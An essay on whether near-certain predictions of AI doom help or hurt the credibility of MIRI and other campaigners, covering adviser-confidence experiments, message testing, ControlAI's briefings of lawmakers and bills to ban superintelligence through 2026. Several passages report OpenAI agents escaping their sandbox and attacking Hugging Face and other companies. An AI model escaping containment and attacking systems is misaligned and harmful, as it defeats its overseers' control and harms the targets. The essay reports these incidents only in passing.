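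Survival can badly damage the credibility of a pessimist who is nearly certain of doom by a near date, but it should do little to the credibility of one who leaves the date open. Soares puts the chance that humanity doesn't have another decade at more than 50%. Suppose a listener gives equal credence to one forecaster who says exactly 50% and another who says 5%. If the decade passes safely, the listener should still give the first forecaster about a 34% chance of having been right, because survival was quite likely under either forecast. If the first forecaster had said 95%, that chance would fall to 5%.

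Leaving the date open can also hurt a forecaster's credibility, because listeners may suspect that nothing could prove the forecast wrong. They can't wait for confirmation either, because no one would survive the catastrophe Soares predicts. Pessimists could help by saying in advance what they expect to see before the catastrophe and what would make them less worried.

The public may not distinguish between AGI and superintelligence. Yudkowsky's 2022 post is about AGI, while the 2025 book warns about superintelligence. Someone who remembers only "AGI will kill us all" will think the prediction has already been tested once companies start calling their products AGI.

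### Confident and hedged advisers

One LessWrong writer thinks much of the resistance to MIRI's views comes from a feeling that it shouldn't be possible to be that confident about something unprecedented. But psychologists have found that people often like very confident advisers. Wake Forest University describes experiments in which college students saw fictional financial advisers estimate the chances that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise. Two thirds said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser than the more cautious one. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) review such work and note that people tend to prefer overconfident advisers, at least when they can't easily learn how accurate the advice was.

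Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when people can find out whether an adviser was right. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant made a guess, heard from an adviser, and could then revise the guess. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. By design, some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five, and participants learned the true weight each time. In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants never learned whether their adviser was right.

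Participants then rated their advisers' credibility, with higher numbers meaning more credible.

| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Hedged adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| The adviser was wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence raised an adviser's credibility until the adviser turned out to be wrong, and then lowered it. Participants who learned nothing about their adviser's accuracy moved their guesses an average of 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer, but only 60% of the way towards a hedged one's. Other participants could pay to check their adviser, and 35% of those with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hedged one.

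Being wrong damaged the confident advisers' reputations more than their influence. In the first experiment, people followed inaccurate advisers less than accurate ones, but how confident the inaccurate ones had sounded made no clear difference. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found a pattern similar to the credibility ratings when they asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Participants looked for a witness who was confident only with good reason, so neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

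Competition among advisers may make this worse. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes another weight-guessing experiment by Moore, in which players bought advice from one of four volunteers over eight rounds. Players could see how confident each adviser was before buying, and the more confident ones sold more, so advisers began giving more and more precise answers. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Answers did not become increasingly precise when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser.

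Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence, so these results suggest that sounding certain should help the pessimists now and could hurt them later. Many critics assume it hurts them already. But the results may not apply to predictions of AI doom. A guess about a stranger's weight isn't shocking, and Sah and colleagues told participants that the advisers had seen full-body photographs and so knew more than the participants did. Politicians have no such assurance about Yudkowsky, and they also hear from experts who are confident that he is wrong.

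"Hedged" also means something different in these experiments. An adviser who is 30% confident in a weight estimate is admitting that it is probably wrong, whereas a moderate who puts the chance of doom at 30% may be quite sure that figure is about right, and can say firmly that a 30% chance of everyone dying is intolerable. The stock experiment is a closer parallel because its advisers were estimating the chance of an event, but people already accept that stocks can rise, while some still need to be persuaded that AI doom is possible.

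### Soares's case for courage

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people respond better to plain conviction than to apology. He says listeners pick up on social cues, so if speakers act as if it is shameful to believe AI will kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful too. Listeners are more likely to take the danger seriously if speakers present AI as an obvious and serious threat. He also recommends pointing out that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers say there is a real problem.

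Soares's first case is a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the most they said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would improve itself and wipe everyone out, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand regulation with strong enforcement. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken a warning about extinction for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors. He asks why people who really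 believed everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. He admits that he and the drafter each read the episode as support for what they already thought.

The main evidence is the praise for the book by Soares and Yudkowsky, and Soares is fairly open about how they collected it. They emailed famous people they didn't know, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some praised the book privately. He thinks they approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time. People they had some remote personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well too. Soares remembers no failures in that group but says there were probably a few, because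 the table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

Five out of seven is impressive, and it counts against the idea that serious people won't read such a book. But the group was tiny and chosen by the people who wanted the praise, and a different group of officials mostly declined. Nobody offered similar readers a more moderate book for comparison. Conviction may also not be enough to win public endorsements. None of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it in public, perhaps because they believed the warning but feared for their own credibility.

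The drafter of SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, which were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept. The drafter still wasn't sure a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

People can show courage in Soares's sense without being nearly certain of doom. He is talking about what people say, not their tone, and he acknowledges that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. In the discussion under the LessWrong version, *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, he describes people who are torn between a 25% and a 90% chance of doom and convey only "wishy-washy uncertainty" when an official asks how bad things look. He would rather they said what they are sure of, which is that companies are recklessly racing to build superintelligence with little idea of what they're doing. People with moderate views can say this honestly.

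One reader strongly agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed but didn't believe the book's title, and suggested that people find a position they do have the courage to defend, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another warned that this approach can also fail to persuade, because people constantly hear that they should pay attention to some remote possibility with enormous stakes, and they have learned to ignore such appeals. Understating the risk can therefore also damage a speaker's credibility.

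A more sceptical reader argued that the dinner shows which beliefs are well received, not how people should express them. This reader knew people who had worked on SB 1047 and were happy to call the companies' lack of constraints ridiculous. The reader thought that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares recalled thinking at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the wider debate, though he said this might be hindsight.

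Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 25% couldn't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying what should happen next. Leftists in Iran said much the same about the Shah's regime, and what followed depended greatly on how it ended. On this view, moderates hedge because they worry that a badly designed halt could make things worse, not out of cowardice.

### What message tests found

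Campaigners have also tested their messages on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. The study aimed to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative.

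Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think it did poorly partly because people avoid reminders of death. They suggest that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may grab attention, but that most of the public may then dismiss it.

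Their test doesn't show this, though it might be true. Participants had to rank the messages, so one had to come last, and someone can believe both warnings but care more about losing their job. The researchers varied the subject and style of the messages, not the stated chance of catastrophe. They also measured how compelling the messages were, not whether people trusted the speaker.

People can also reject a warning that doesn't claim certainty. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no probability. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 31.2% of respondents disagreed with the statement. Their most common reason, by a wide margin, was that other priorities were more important. A moderate who put the chance of doom at 20%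 would face the same objection.

More recent tests suggest that a real incident may matter more than how sure the speaker sounds. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

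Engagious then replaced those warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed real.

The company's summary gives no sample sizes or scores, and the company had also changed other parts of the script. The new version included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have helped by itself. Still, the result makes sense, because a listener who can't judge whether Altman's fears are reasonable can understand that an AI broke out and attacked somebody.

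Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe many of its miraculous claims about health, longevity and the economy. So people may distrust extreme predictions about AI in general, including optimistic ones. Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, which means campaigners may not need to convince people of doom to win support for some regulation.

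People can believe in the danger without supporting the pessimists' remedy. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, found that a majority preferred measures to make AI deployment safe over either an outright ban or no rules. A politician might therefore accept the warning and still think calling for a ban would make them look extreme.

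### Soares at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event on the book that March. Soares, a leading pessimist, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions at the end.

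Before and after the event, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The effect depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

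| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what we would expect from the experiments on advisers, since newcomers are less able to check a confident speaker's claims. A simpler explanation, though, is that the experts had already heard the arguments. Only two experts lowered their estimates, so their apparent shift could easily be due to chance.

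The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and already put the risk far higher than most AI researchers do. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they found Soares unconvincing, the results would overstate how persuasive he was. There was no control group, and some people may have raised their answers because they thought the organisers wanted them to.

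The results count against the idea that a pessimist always repels listeners, at least those willing to give him an hour. But the median answer after the event fell in the 60% to 80% range, so the typical listener wasn't nearly certain of doom, even assuming nobody would restrain the companies. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask whether the audience found Soares credible, and there was no comparison event at which he made the same case but put the risk at 40%.

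### Companies that warn and build

In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*, which summarised the charge from his *New York Times* op-ed. He imagines Ford publishing a slick report saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same that month when it published a report on AI that could improve itself beyond human control. Amanpour and Company later interviewed him about the charge on television.

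Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products could destroy the economy or the human race, they should stop at once and use all their resources to stop everyone else. If they don't, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like ordinary companies, explaining what their products are good for and promising not to cause existential damage.

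A third possibility is that a company sincerely believes somebody will build dangerous AI whatever it does, and that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. But a cynical company would say the same thing, and the public can't easily tell the two apart. One of Newport's readers thought fossil fuel companies were a better comparison than Ford, since they knew their business was dangerous and kept making money from it. Another replied that fossil fuel companies had hidden the danger, while AI companies advertise it.

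Newport's charge doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no AI to sell and demand the halt that he says an honest company would call for. The more certain a company says it is that its product will kill everyone, the harder it is to explain why it keeps building. For campaigners, by contrast, a high P(doom) makes the demand to stop look more consistent. Soares has given up saving for retirement, so he at least acts as if he believes what he says.

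Newport and Soares both assume that people notice when someone's actions don't match their warnings. Soares applied this reasoning to a bill that required annual reports in response to the threat of extinction. He is easier on the companies. In the LessWrong discussion, his examples of courageous speech include a developer who says nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence but is building it anyway, believing they will do it better than the next person. Newport would presumably call that doom trolling.

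The companies' credibility problem can still hurt campaigners, because a voter who has heard several people predict catastrophe may not remember which of them were selling AI. The conservatives in the first round of focus groups weren't persuaded by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, though Engagious doesn't say whether the participants suspected a sales pitch. Soares tells his allies to answer sceptics by citing the heads of AI companies. If the public comes to agree with Newport, citing them will make the pessimists sound less believable.

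## What public alarm has gained in policy

Pessimists can answer many of these complaints by pointing out that politicians who ignored the danger for years now debate it. They say alarm achieved this after caution had failed.

Between 2023 and the end of November 2026, people worried about AI won a great deal of attention, such as debates and questions in hearings, and a fair amount of stated support, such as officials putting their names to letters or bills. But neither Britain nor the United States passed a law against building superintelligence. Most of the people who got officials' attention stopped well short of saying that doom was nearly certain.

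### The call for a shutdown and the one-sentence statement

In March 2023, Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling on governments to shut down AI development. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, backed by an enforceable international agreement. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

In an interview the day after it appeared, he said he had thought governments were very unlikely to agree, but friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea. He had assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the idea had no popular support, and it seemed foolish and undignified not even to say what should happen. He denied having any subtler purpose and remained as gloomy as ever, saying, "I think we are all going to die."

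His forecast didn't stop him from asking for help, but it may have delayed him, since he had ruled out a political rescue in his 2022 post.

The interviewer worried that campaigners would seem to be raising a false alarm, and asked why they shouldn't wait for a more dangerous model if the public would support a halt only once. Yudkowsky agreed that existing systems weren't dangerous, and thought the next generation probably wouldn't end the world either. But he couldn't predict how capable it would be, and by then AI might be so widely used that stopping would be harder. That's a good answer, and someone who put the chance of doom at 20% could give it too.

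When the interviewer asked whether anybody in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they broadly understood the problem, Yudkowsky said no.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, published later that spring, has been more useful to campaigners. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who take the danger seriously without calling doom near-certain. Because the statement gave no probability, people who disagreed widely about the odds could all sign it.

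Later in 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their P(doom). Senators and their staff listened and took notes. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, who attended, said that at the start of the year MIRI would not have predicted this much interest. Schumer's question is a rare case of a senior official asking for the number itself, but it did not commit anyone to anything.

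MIRI thought the one-sentence statement and Hinton's and Bengio's public comments had been pivotal. It was also pleased with how people received Yudkowsky's article. So even the leading pessimists gave much of the credit to people who hadn't said doom was nearly certain.

### MIRI puts politics first

*MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) explains that MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of research partly because it had become more hopeful, though only "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. It had also become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time.

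MIRI's main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood the problem far better and could keep such systems from reckless people. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI would continue some alignment research, but doubted it would succeed unless policy provided more time. It also started a small team to work on the technical side of regulation.

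Even so, MIRI thought its political work was very unlikely to save humanity. It chose that work because it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed, which is the reasoning of "death with dignity" applied in practice.

One staff member disagreed and thought MIRI's real advantage was in research. This person expected more from influencing decision-makers at the companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. That caution about regulation has so far proved right in the case of a halt.

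One reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. The number of technical safety researchers has roughly doubled since 2022, which doesn't suggest that MIRI scared many away. Its political influence is harder to judge because other groups soon took up the demand for a halt.

### Briefing British lawmakers

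ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, has published unusually detailed accounts of talking plainly to lawmakers about extinction. The first, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), describes meetings with more than 70 members of the Westminster Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 80% to 85% of them knew little about AI beyond occasional use of tools like ChatGPT, and a staffer told her it was "only good for chicken recipes".

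One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign in public. Staffers and MPs had all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", she recalls in her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). Their mistake supports Soares's advice to speak plainly.

She shows lawmakers the 2023 statement and its list of signatories instead of simply announcing that AI could kill everyone. When a campaigner makes that claim, lawmakers ask how it could happen, and she thinks she lacks the authority to make the case convincingly on her own. Lawmakers scan the names, sometimes remarking, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Once they wonder what could be worrying these people, she explains that developers grow AI systems from data instead of programming them line by line, and don't really understand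 how the results work.

ControlAI asks lawmakers to support its *Campaign Statement*, which begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

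Supporters of the statement endorse a conditional warning and a policy that the government had already promised. They don't give a probability of doom or, strictly speaking, even say that AI could cause extinction, only that important people have said it matters. They also don't commit to voting for any particular bill, and the statement doesn't mention a ban.

The campaign grew quickly. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, gives the most recent count.

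| Date | Lawmakers briefed or meetings held | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 lawmakers | About one in three of them |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | More than 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 |

By May 2026, nearly half of the lawmakers who met with the campaign and didn't already support it had signed, though this counts only those who agreed to a meeting. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so only about 7% of MPs had signed.

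García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. The later signatures are therefore weaker evidence that the argument itself persuades people. García Martínez also works for ControlAI, and lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with it, as the assessment discloses. The count isn't in much doubt, since ControlAI names its supporters and MLex's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* also reported it.

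Most of this success came from private conversations rather than public alarm. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that the emails alone won only five to ten supporters. About three people lobbying Parliament won far more by arranging meetings and following up.

García Martínez also advises campaigners not to rely on sounding sure. She says confidence is "cheap and often suspect" in Parliament, where people are always trying to influence members. She prefers to be open about how certain she is and to show that she knows the details. In the experiments on advisers, people usually found confidence persuasive when they couldn't check it, but the participants were students guessing strangers' weights, not politicians used to being lobbied. Her advice is a practitioner's judgement, and ControlAI hasn't tested her approach against a more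 confident pitch.

ControlAI's main claim is that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably, and by early 2026 it was openly arguing for a ban. It describes the danger much as MIRI does but, unlike MIRI, doesn't tell lawmakers they will probably fail to prevent it.

Even its approach can leave people feeling helpless. One lawmaker stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical next steps much earlier. An unconditional forecast of doom would make the lawmaker's question harder to answer.

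### From signatures to bills

ControlAI's supporters have since proposed legislation. On 18 March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs put forward an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened critical infrastructure or large numbers of lives. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

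Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would make breaking the ban a criminal offence and require the government to seek a similar ban worldwide. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". His warning was alarming but conditional, since he didn't predict that anyone would build superintelligent AI. He presented the ban as a matter of national sovereignty.

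Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They backed much greater demands than those in ControlAI's original statement, so their support means more.

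The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support.

By the end of November, Burnham himself had warned a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could cause significant harm, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He said controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year and that he hoped leaders would sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027.

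The compact would give the 70 lawmakers part of what they had asked for, but not the ban. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists his four proposed safeguards: people should keep control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess the companies, and AI should benefit the public. A company could accept all four and still try to build superintelligence. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

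Burnham and the House of Lords Library both took the risk of losing control of AI seriously without calling it near-certain. Burnham said Britain's AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In a briefing on loss of control, the Library called the likelihood and effects of the risk uncertain.

### Hoaxes and bills in Washington

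In September 2026, some of the most prominent American calls for restraint came from AI company leaders who warned of serious risk but intended to keep building. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that companies should pace their progress so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

*AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), an opinion piece in The Jakarta Post, argues that politicians can no longer easily dismiss such calls as coming from outsiders. President Trump had already dismissed them. In a week when AI company staff, members of Congress and the EU were calling for limits, he said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). On 13 September, after Amodei's appeal, he criticised people who wanted to slow AI down (AFP, *Trump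 dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces*, 2026).

The next day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026) describes in *I am the Hoax Buster* how he put fears about AI on his list of hoaxes, alongside climate change and his own impeachments. He asked why company heads would want rules that could cripple their businesses, and said a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. He also phoned in to a technology conference in Los Angeles to assure the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

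Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. Under the bills, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules. Until it was fully staffed and had written them, nobody could train or modify an AI system above a size threshold that would start at 10²⁵ computing operations. The bills would also permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

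These measures are close to the halt Yudkowsky wanted in 2023, at least within one country. But both bills went to committee, and neither has become law. The Trump administration has ruled out compulsory licences for new models. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), the administration prefers to have developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies examine powerful models before release.

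Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, then called for her party to put a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of its agenda on "day 1". The election was not necessarily a vote for the ban. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them, but people there were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and the strain on local services, concerns that don't depend on any view about extinction.

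That month, members of Trump's AI task force met to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* links the meeting to the escaped OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face over the summer. The task force also discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents, but the administration did not announce any mandatory reporting. Trump's advisers were taking AI attacks seriously, though he still had not accepted the broader warning about AI.

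### What else could explain the attention

By autumn 2026, politicians had several reasons to worry about AI that had nothing to do with Yudkowsky. AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked real companies, AI was improving quickly, and the people building it were asking for restraint. Any of these could have attracted attention if MIRI had never existed.

ControlAI already had more than 100 supporters in February 2026, and MPs had called for a ban in debates the previous December. The Hugging Face attack and Amodei's September appeal came later, so they can't explain that support. But they could explain why more than 70 lawmakers were willing in September to back a specific ban, which went much further than ControlAI's original statement.

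García Martínez gives two other reasons for the earlier progress. People had used AI tools to make sexualised fake images on a large scale, which led some lawmakers to doubt that existing laws were adequate. AI was also becoming visible in everyday life. She was taken aback herself when she first saw a self-driving car on her street.

The reasons Burnham gave in November also suggest that events influenced him. He said AI that builds better AI without human help had "come a lot closer in recent months". He disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, and said the country's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's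 office too, but there is no way to tell how much that mattered.

Politicians may give the reasons that sound most respectable, so Burnham's account doesn't prove that campaigns had no influence. A hacked benefits system is easier to mention to a committee than a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, the focus groups on AI messages also found a real incident more convincing than warnings from famous people.

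Events alone don't determine what governments do. British and American officials knew about the same escaped agents and the same warnings from company heads, but Burnham planned an international agreement while Trump called the danger a hoax. The larger difference is surely Trump himself, but another is that ControlAI had been briefing British lawmakers since late 2024. In the United States, it had little more than one full-time person doing this work, who met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months.

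The pessimists have a better claim to have influenced the remedy. In 2023, Yudkowsky asked for an international halt that he considered very unlikely. MIRI then made securing such a halt its main policy goal, and by September 2026 there were bills in both Westminster and Congress to ban superintelligence. Others wanted this too, but the pessimists asked for it when many people who worried about AI considered it hopeless. If they kept the idea under discussion until events made it seem reasonable, that was an achievement.

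It isn't clear that advocates had to be nearly certain of doom to ask for a ban. A person who puts the chance at 20% can want a ban just as much, and lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement without hearing a forecast. Someone who considered doom almost inevitable might ask for a ban sooner because nothing milder would seem worth the trouble. But near-certainty can also discourage someone from asking, as Yudkowsky's delay suggests.

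MIRI now talks to the public much as ControlAI does. In November 2026, MIRI's Aaron Scher told a programme on TVW, Washington State's public affairs channel, that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". He gave no probability of his own but said the median AI researcher saw something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it".

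### Organised opposition

Critics argue that the enemies alarm has made should be weighed against its gains. Trump's adviser David Sacks attributes the warnings to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections. The Talking Points Memo opinion piece *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump has since told people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI and called anyone who refuses "THE ENEMY!" The piece also calls Yudkowsky and Soares the clearest voices of the doomsday school, which makes them obvious targets for people who want to mock it.

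Some officials who might accept regulation are also tired of the subject. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a growing "monumental political liability" in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House. Even officials who like AI wish its founders would be quiet and build their products safely, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026). By talking about global catastrophe and conscious machines, these leaders are said to have turned a complicated debate about regulation into an "impossible moral panic".

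This complaint is about company heads, most of whom are not near-certain of doom. In his September posts, Trump was also responding to warnings from inside the industry, including Amodei's request for a slower pace. So a speaker can provoke ridicule without putting the chance of doom at 95%. Years of more extreme predictions may have made Trump's allies more likely to hear a moderate warning as a doomsday prophecy, but nobody has shown this.

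The industry's money is a more serious obstacle than the mockery. García Martínez writes that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million through two new political funds before the 2026 elections to defeat politicians they considered unhelpful to AI. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies over 15 months, compared with about one for ControlAI.

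Not all of this is a reaction to alarm. Companies lobby against rules that would cost them money whether or not anyone predicts extinction, and the cryptocurrency industry used the same strategy to defeat its opponents in elections. But a proposal to halt AI development and imprison people who disobey gives companies more reason to fight than a proposal for annual reports. The pessimists would accept that stronger opposition in order to ask for what they think is necessary.

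LeCun objects to the rules themselves. He thinks the greater danger is that a few companies will control AI, and through it most of what people read and see. Some sceptics add that fear of doomsday could produce regulations that large companies can afford and small competitors can't. The American bills would at least stop large companies too, because their pause applies to the systems that cost the most to train.

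Opposition may do lasting damage if it divides people by party. García Martínez had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react very differently to her briefings, but found that their backgrounds mattered more than their parties. Members of both parties, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party signed the September letter to Burnham. In the United States, the president has put AI safety on the same list as the Russia investigation, and the best-known bills to ban superintelligence come from Democrats and Sanders, an independent who sits with them. Even if the new Congress passes one of these bills, the bill will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

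## Whether the warnings add to the danger

Some critics say the warnings make the world more dangerous. A frightened person might attack the people who build AI. A government that hears how powerful AI could become might hurry to build it first. AI models might also learn to behave badly from predictions that they will, because companies train them on text from the internet.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

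Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and tried to set it on fire. Nobody was hurt. The federal complaint alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). California prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

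Most of the evidence about the attacker's motive comes from his own writing. The federal complaint quotes him on "our impending extinction". Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that police found him carrying a document that called for killing AI company heads and their investors. He had also published essays online in the months before the attack. In one, quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026), he wrote that a few men at the top had already chosen to build AI, and asked whether everyone else should "just lay back" and allow it.

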